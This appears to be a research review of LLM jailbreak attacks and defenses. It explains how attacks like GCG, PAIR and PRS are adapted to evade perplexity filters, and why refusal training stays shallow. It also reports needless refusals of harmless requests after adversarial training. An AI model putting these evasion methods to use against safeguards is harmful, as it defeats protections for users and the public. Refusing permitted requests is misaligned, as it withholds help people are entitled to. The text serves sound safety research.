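All these results come from static tests, which reuse attacks made without the defense in place. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defense and redesigns the attack to beat it. Robey and colleagues call adaptive testing the gold standard for measuring robustness, because a real attacker who keeps getting blocked will try something else.

The static test in the PAIR paper probably makes both defenses look stronger than they are. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on undefended models, then sent the successful prompts to the defended ones. If the filter had been in place from the start, PAIR could have treated a blocked prompt like any other failure and written a new one, up to its limit of 90 prompts. Its success rate on GPT-3.5 might have been well above 17%.

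GCG needs a bigger change, because nothing in its loss rewards ordinary-looking text. Jain and colleagues tried adding a second term:

L = (1 − a) × L_target + a × L_ppl

Here L_target is GCG's usual loss, L_ppl measures how improbable the suffix is, and a sets the balance between them. At a = 0.1, almost every suffix got past the plain filter, but only about one in five got past the windowed one. Larger values of a made the attack useless. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the jailbreak rate from 32% to 52% and the share of suffixes that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

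This was a surprisingly good result for such a simple defense. Attackers had repeatedly broken similar detectors for image classifiers, where they can adjust pixels smoothly to fool the classifier and the detector at once. Jain and colleagues left open whether the filter was strong or the search methods of 2023 were weak. SmoothLLM also withstood an adaptive version of GCG that Robey and colleagues ran against a simplified copy of the defense, but weak search methods could explain that result too.

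Later results suggest that the search methods were a large part of the problem. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Boreiko and colleagues put several attacks under the same perplexity limit and adapted each one to stay within it. They calculated perplexity by estimating each token's probability only from how often it follows the previous token in a large collection of text. Perplexity scores from different language models aren't comparable, and it's hard to tell why a model gave a text a high score, whereas a high score on this measure can be traced to specific rare pairs of tokens.

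Under this limit, the average success rate was 24% for GCG, 13% for PAIR and 82% for PRS, an attack that Maksym Andriushchenko and two co-authors devised. PRS puts the harmful request into a hand-written template and adds a suffix. It then changes tokens in the suffix at random and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to agree.

The PRS results show that a static test can make a filter look like a complete defense when it isn't. When Boreiko and colleagues ran ordinary PRS prompts through the filter, the attack's success rate fell from 89% to 0%. After they adapted the attack, it succeeded 82% of the time.

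Token-level attacks therefore don't have to produce text that a perplexity filter will catch. GCG's suffixes are gibberish because its search can use any token, and most combinations of tokens are gibberish. A perplexity limit rules out most of these combinations, but even if it allowed only 100 of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens at each position, 10⁴⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens would remain.

The adapted suffixes still read oddly, however. A word-pair filter checks only neighboring tokens, so it would accept nonsense like "at the end of a lot to be the first time", in which every pair is common. A person would spot such a suffix at once, and a filter based on a full language model is more likely to catch it than a word-pair filter because it uses all the earlier tokens. A stricter limit also made the attacks less successful in Boreiko and colleagues' tests, though stricter limits generally block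 more harmless prompts.

The 82% is not a clear win for token-level attacks either, because the hand-written template in PRS is itself a prompt-level attack. GCG and PAIR make a cleaner comparison, and the gap between them is only 11 points. Even that gap doesn't show that the filter hurts PAIR more than GCG. PAIR's prompts rarely have high perplexity, so its 13% probably reflects how hard the target models were to persuade more than it reflects the perplexity limit.

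Newer detectors try to catch optimized suffixes that are also fluent. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, note that such a suffix can bring the whole prompt's perplexity down to normal. A windowed filter may still find a spike, but a single spike isn't good evidence of an attack, since an unusual name could cause one too. Their method measures the model's uncertainty about each token, using the system prompt as a baseline, and looks for uncertainty that rises and stays high. This could catch a suffix that no single window would reveal. It's less likely to help against PAIR, which writes the whole prompt in one style, with no suffix where the text would change.

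## What the attacks show about refusal training

PAIR rewords a harmful request while keeping its goal, which is often enough to get an answer from a model that refuses the plain version. This suggests that refusal training teaches models to recognize certain phrasings rather than harmful intent. If so, more refusal examples of the same kind won't help much, because attackers can keep finding new phrasings.

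Refusal training often fails on kinds of prompts that it didn't cover, but some models resist reworded requests far better than others. A successful jailbreak also doesn't prove that the model failed to recognize the request as harmful.

### The argument from rewording

PAIR got GPT-4 to answer about half of the test requests. This is the main support for the argument that refusal training doesn't teach a model why a request is dangerous, since someone who understood the danger wouldn't agree to the request just because it was framed as a scene from a novel.

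But PAIR almost never worked on Llama-2 or Claude, which Chao and colleagues credit to "extensive safety fine-tuning". If they are right, refusal training can resist rewording, and the argument applies only to weak training.

Their experiment can't confirm this, because it compares finished models, not training methods. Vicuna, which PAIR jailbroke most often, had no RLHF, so its results show little about RLHF. Llama-2 also ran with its default system prompt, which stressed safety and may account for some of the model's resistance.

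In a broader comparison, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 attacks and 33 models and defenses. Success rates were similar for large and small models of the same family but differed widely between families. This suggests that training matters, although families differ in more than their safety training.

The argument also has a logical gap, because an attack's success rate doesn't show why the model complied. Rewording can hide the purpose of a request, so even a model that judges intent well might be fooled. Or the model might recognize that the request is harmful and answer anyway, because its training also rewards following instructions.

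### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and tested them by building attacks around each.

Wei and colleagues called one cause of safety training failures "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these goals against each other. In one test, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an enthusiastic sentence agreeing to help, and it answered 22% of 32 harmful requests. When they told it to begin with "Hello!" instead, it answered 6%, so the content of the opening mattered, not just the instruction to use one.

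The other is mismatched generalization. A model's original training text covers far more than its safety training does, so the model can understand prompts that it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when they were in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-3.5 answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them, so GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack.

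Mismatched generalization is close to the claim that models learn to refuse particular phrasings. With competing objectives, by contrast, the model may recognize the harm and still comply. PAIR's role-plays could work in either way, because they look very different from a blunt one-line request and also give the model a part to play.

The clearest case of narrow training in the paper is Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. A popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 but none with Claude. Claude even refused a harmless request inside the same role-play, so it seems to have learned to refuse the format. A combination of several other techniques still worked on Claude for 84% of the requests, and at least one of the 28 attacks worked for each request.

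Wei and colleagues call their confirmation indirect because they couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine several techniques. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes both reasons as a hypothesis and the failures as poorly understood.

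### The first few tokens

GCG optimizes only the opening of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why this is often enough. The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token, h₁. Once that token is in place, the rest of the reply may be as likely as it was before training. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

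"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" shows that starting a reply with a refusal can make even a model without safety training look safe. The base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The safety-trained version refused almost all the requests, but when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

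The two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful reply and much less after that.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse partway through a reply. People who write example replies don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. RLHF scores the model's own replies, and once its replies to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what the model would have written after a different opening.

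Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They used 256 harmful requests and, half the time, put part of a harmful answer before the refusal. After this training, starting the model's response with five harmful tokens led to a harmful answer only 2.8% of the time. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, and the model lost little general usefulness.

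This is good evidence that GCG exploits shallow alignment, but GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests. That fits the earlier finding on Gemma 2 that GCG suffixes do more than produce an agreeable opening.

Shallow alignment explains less about PAIR than about GCG. Any jailbreak has to keep the model from opening with a refusal, but shallow alignment doesn't explain why putting the request in a story would help do that. The reasons Wei and colleagues give for why jailbreaks work fit PAIR better.

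### Training on one attack and testing with another

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it so that it learns to refuse them. If this taught a model to recognize harm, training on one kind of attack should also protect it against others.

Mazeika and colleagues built a version called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which uses GCG attacks. They kept a pool of 180 GCG prompts and went on optimizing them against the model as it trained, so the attacks adapted to the defense. For a prompt x with an agreeable target opening t and a fixed refusal r, R2D2 minimizes

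L = −log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + L_chat

The term with t penalizes the model for agreeing, the term with r rewards it for refusing, and L_chat preserves its ordinary chat ability.

GCG succeeded against R2D2 only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2. The best comparison for judging the training itself is Zephyr-7B, which comes from the same base model but had no adversarial training. These are the success rates on HarmBench's 200 standard requests:

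| Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% |

R2D2 refused 198 of the 200 plain requests and every GCG attack, but PAIR still succeeded on more than half. This is better evidence for the argument from rewording than PAIR's results on GPT-4, because R2D2's training method is public and there is a similar model to compare it with. The result shows that training can produce refusals that depend heavily on wording, but not that all refusal training does so. R2D2 was trained against GCG, which leaves the request itself unchanged, so its training did little to teach it to refuse reworded requests.

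*MIXAT* (2025) tests whether training against one kind of attack protects against the other. Some of its models trained on PAP, a set of persuasive paraphrases based on the same work as PAIR's three styles. Others trained on changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Changing these numbers is much faster than searching for tokens, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any real text. The paper's own method, MixAT, trains on embedding changes applied to both paraphrases and plain requests.

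The table shows results for Zephyr-7B on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | PAP | At least one of seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
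| Embedding changes only | 5% | 42.5% | 40% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 15% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |

Training on paraphrases helped much more against PAIR than against GCG. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, however, it barely helped against PAIR, whose success rate fell from 97.5% to 92.5%, and didn't help against GCG, whose success rate rose from 70% to 80%. Training on embedding changes helped more against GCG than against PAIR. On Llama-3-8B, it cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% but left PAIR's at about 70%. Protection against one family of attacks therefore doesn't reliably carry over to the other.

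MixAT did well against both PAIR and GCG, although it used neither in training. The PAIR result isn't very surprising, because PAIR is similar to PAP, which MixAT did train on, but GCG suffixes look nothing like PAP's paraphrases. Adversarial training can therefore generalize beyond the attacks it uses, if those attacks are varied enough.

PAIR's 7.5% success rate against R2D2 is far below the 57.5% in HarmBench. PAIR's results can vary a lot between runs. In three runs against the model trained on embedding changes, it succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time. Its results also depend on the choice of requests. On 40 harmful requests from another collection, PAIR succeeded against R2D2 87.5% of the time. The 7.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that training on GCG protects against PAIR. The 15% for paraphrase training is also uncertain, because other tables in *MIXAT* list it as 32.5%.

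Chao and colleagues propose using PAIR to generate data for safety fine-tuning. The paraphrase results suggest that this would help against PAIR and similar attacks but do much less against GCG. Developers would probably also need to keep generating new prompts during training. When the MixAT researchers generated all their attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack worked rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. PAIR is fast enough to generate prompts during training, but Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes to produce a single GCG prompt.

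### The cost in harmless requests

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so a low attack success rate means little on its own. The harmless requests in the table come from XSTest, a test designed to catch needless refusals. Zephyr originally answered 98.8% of them. MixAT reduced this to 74%, and R2D2 reduced it to 33.6%.

MixAT reduced the share of harmless requests answered even more on other models, from 98% to 40% on Llama-3-8B and from 98.8% to 47.2% on Qwen2.5-32B. Some of its robustness must therefore come from making models refuse more in general. But Zephyr trained with MixAT still answered 97.5% of a separate set of 40 simple harmless questions, so it didn't refuse indiscriminately.

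These needless refusals support the argument from rewording more directly than jailbreaks do. A model may comply with a jailbreak because the attacker hid the intent behind it. But when a model refuses a harmless request, it is probably reacting to the wording or the topic, since there is no harmful intent to detect.

Results from one MixAT variant, which applied the embedding changes only to paraphrases, suggest that a model can become much harder to jailbreak without refusing many more harmless requests. The variant answered 93.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, while PAIR succeeded 0% of the time and GCG 2.5%. However, it also answered 7.5% of plain harmful requests. The 93.6% figure may be partly luck, because three training runs of standard MixAT that differed only in their random seed answered anywhere from 62.8% to 88.4% of the harmless requests.

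### Current models

Newer models generally resist simple rewording better than GPT-4 did in 2024. In the August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues, four of the six open models, with no added defense, refused all 100 public jailbreak prompts. TAP also rarely succeeded against GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' prompt injection tests.

Some developers now train models to reason about safety before they answer. OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to recall written safety rules and apply them to the request. This could help against PAIR, because a model that reasons about a story's purpose may notice the harmful request inside it.

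Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that reasoning often makes little difference to whether a model refuses. They studied four open reasoning models with up to about 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier could use a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76–88% (chance is 50%). Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

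Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more requests of both kinds, while the other three models tended to answer more of both. Existing methods for encouraging safety reasoning mostly made the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

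An early decision can be a good one, since many requests are easy to judge. Ri and colleagues didn't test PAIR or GCG, and larger closed models may use their reasoning better. Even so, a model may write about safety rules without using them to decide. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow, but it relies on Qi and colleagues' work for that claim.

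Developers also put classifiers around the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that screens prompts and another that screens replies as the model writes them. A reply classifier doesn't depend on whether the prompt is gibberish or fluent, so it avoids the main weakness of a perplexity filter. The paper lists GCG among the attacks its classifiers mitigate.

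*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in which a classifier judges each reply together with its prompt. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on most questions in an area. The eight target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No attack got answers to all eight in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

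This is strong evidence because the testers could adapt their attacks to the defense, but it covers only a few subjects, and a clean result isn't a guarantee. Official testing of an earlier version also found no universal jailbreak of that kind, but experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. The low flag rate isn't comparable with the XSTest results because ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline requests.

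The classifiers' success also shows little about refusal training, since they can stop a harmful reply after the model has agreed to write it. One component, a probe, is more informative. Cunningham and colleagues found that this simple classifier, which reads the model's internal activations, picked up signals missed by separate classifiers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful from harmless content more clearly as the model gets further into a harmful reply.

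These results suggest that models register more than phrasing. A model can have information about harm that doesn't affect whether it refuses, which fits competing objectives and shallow alignment better than a simple failure to recognize harm. But that information may come from harmful text the model has already written, so the results don't show that it recognized the intent behind the prompt.
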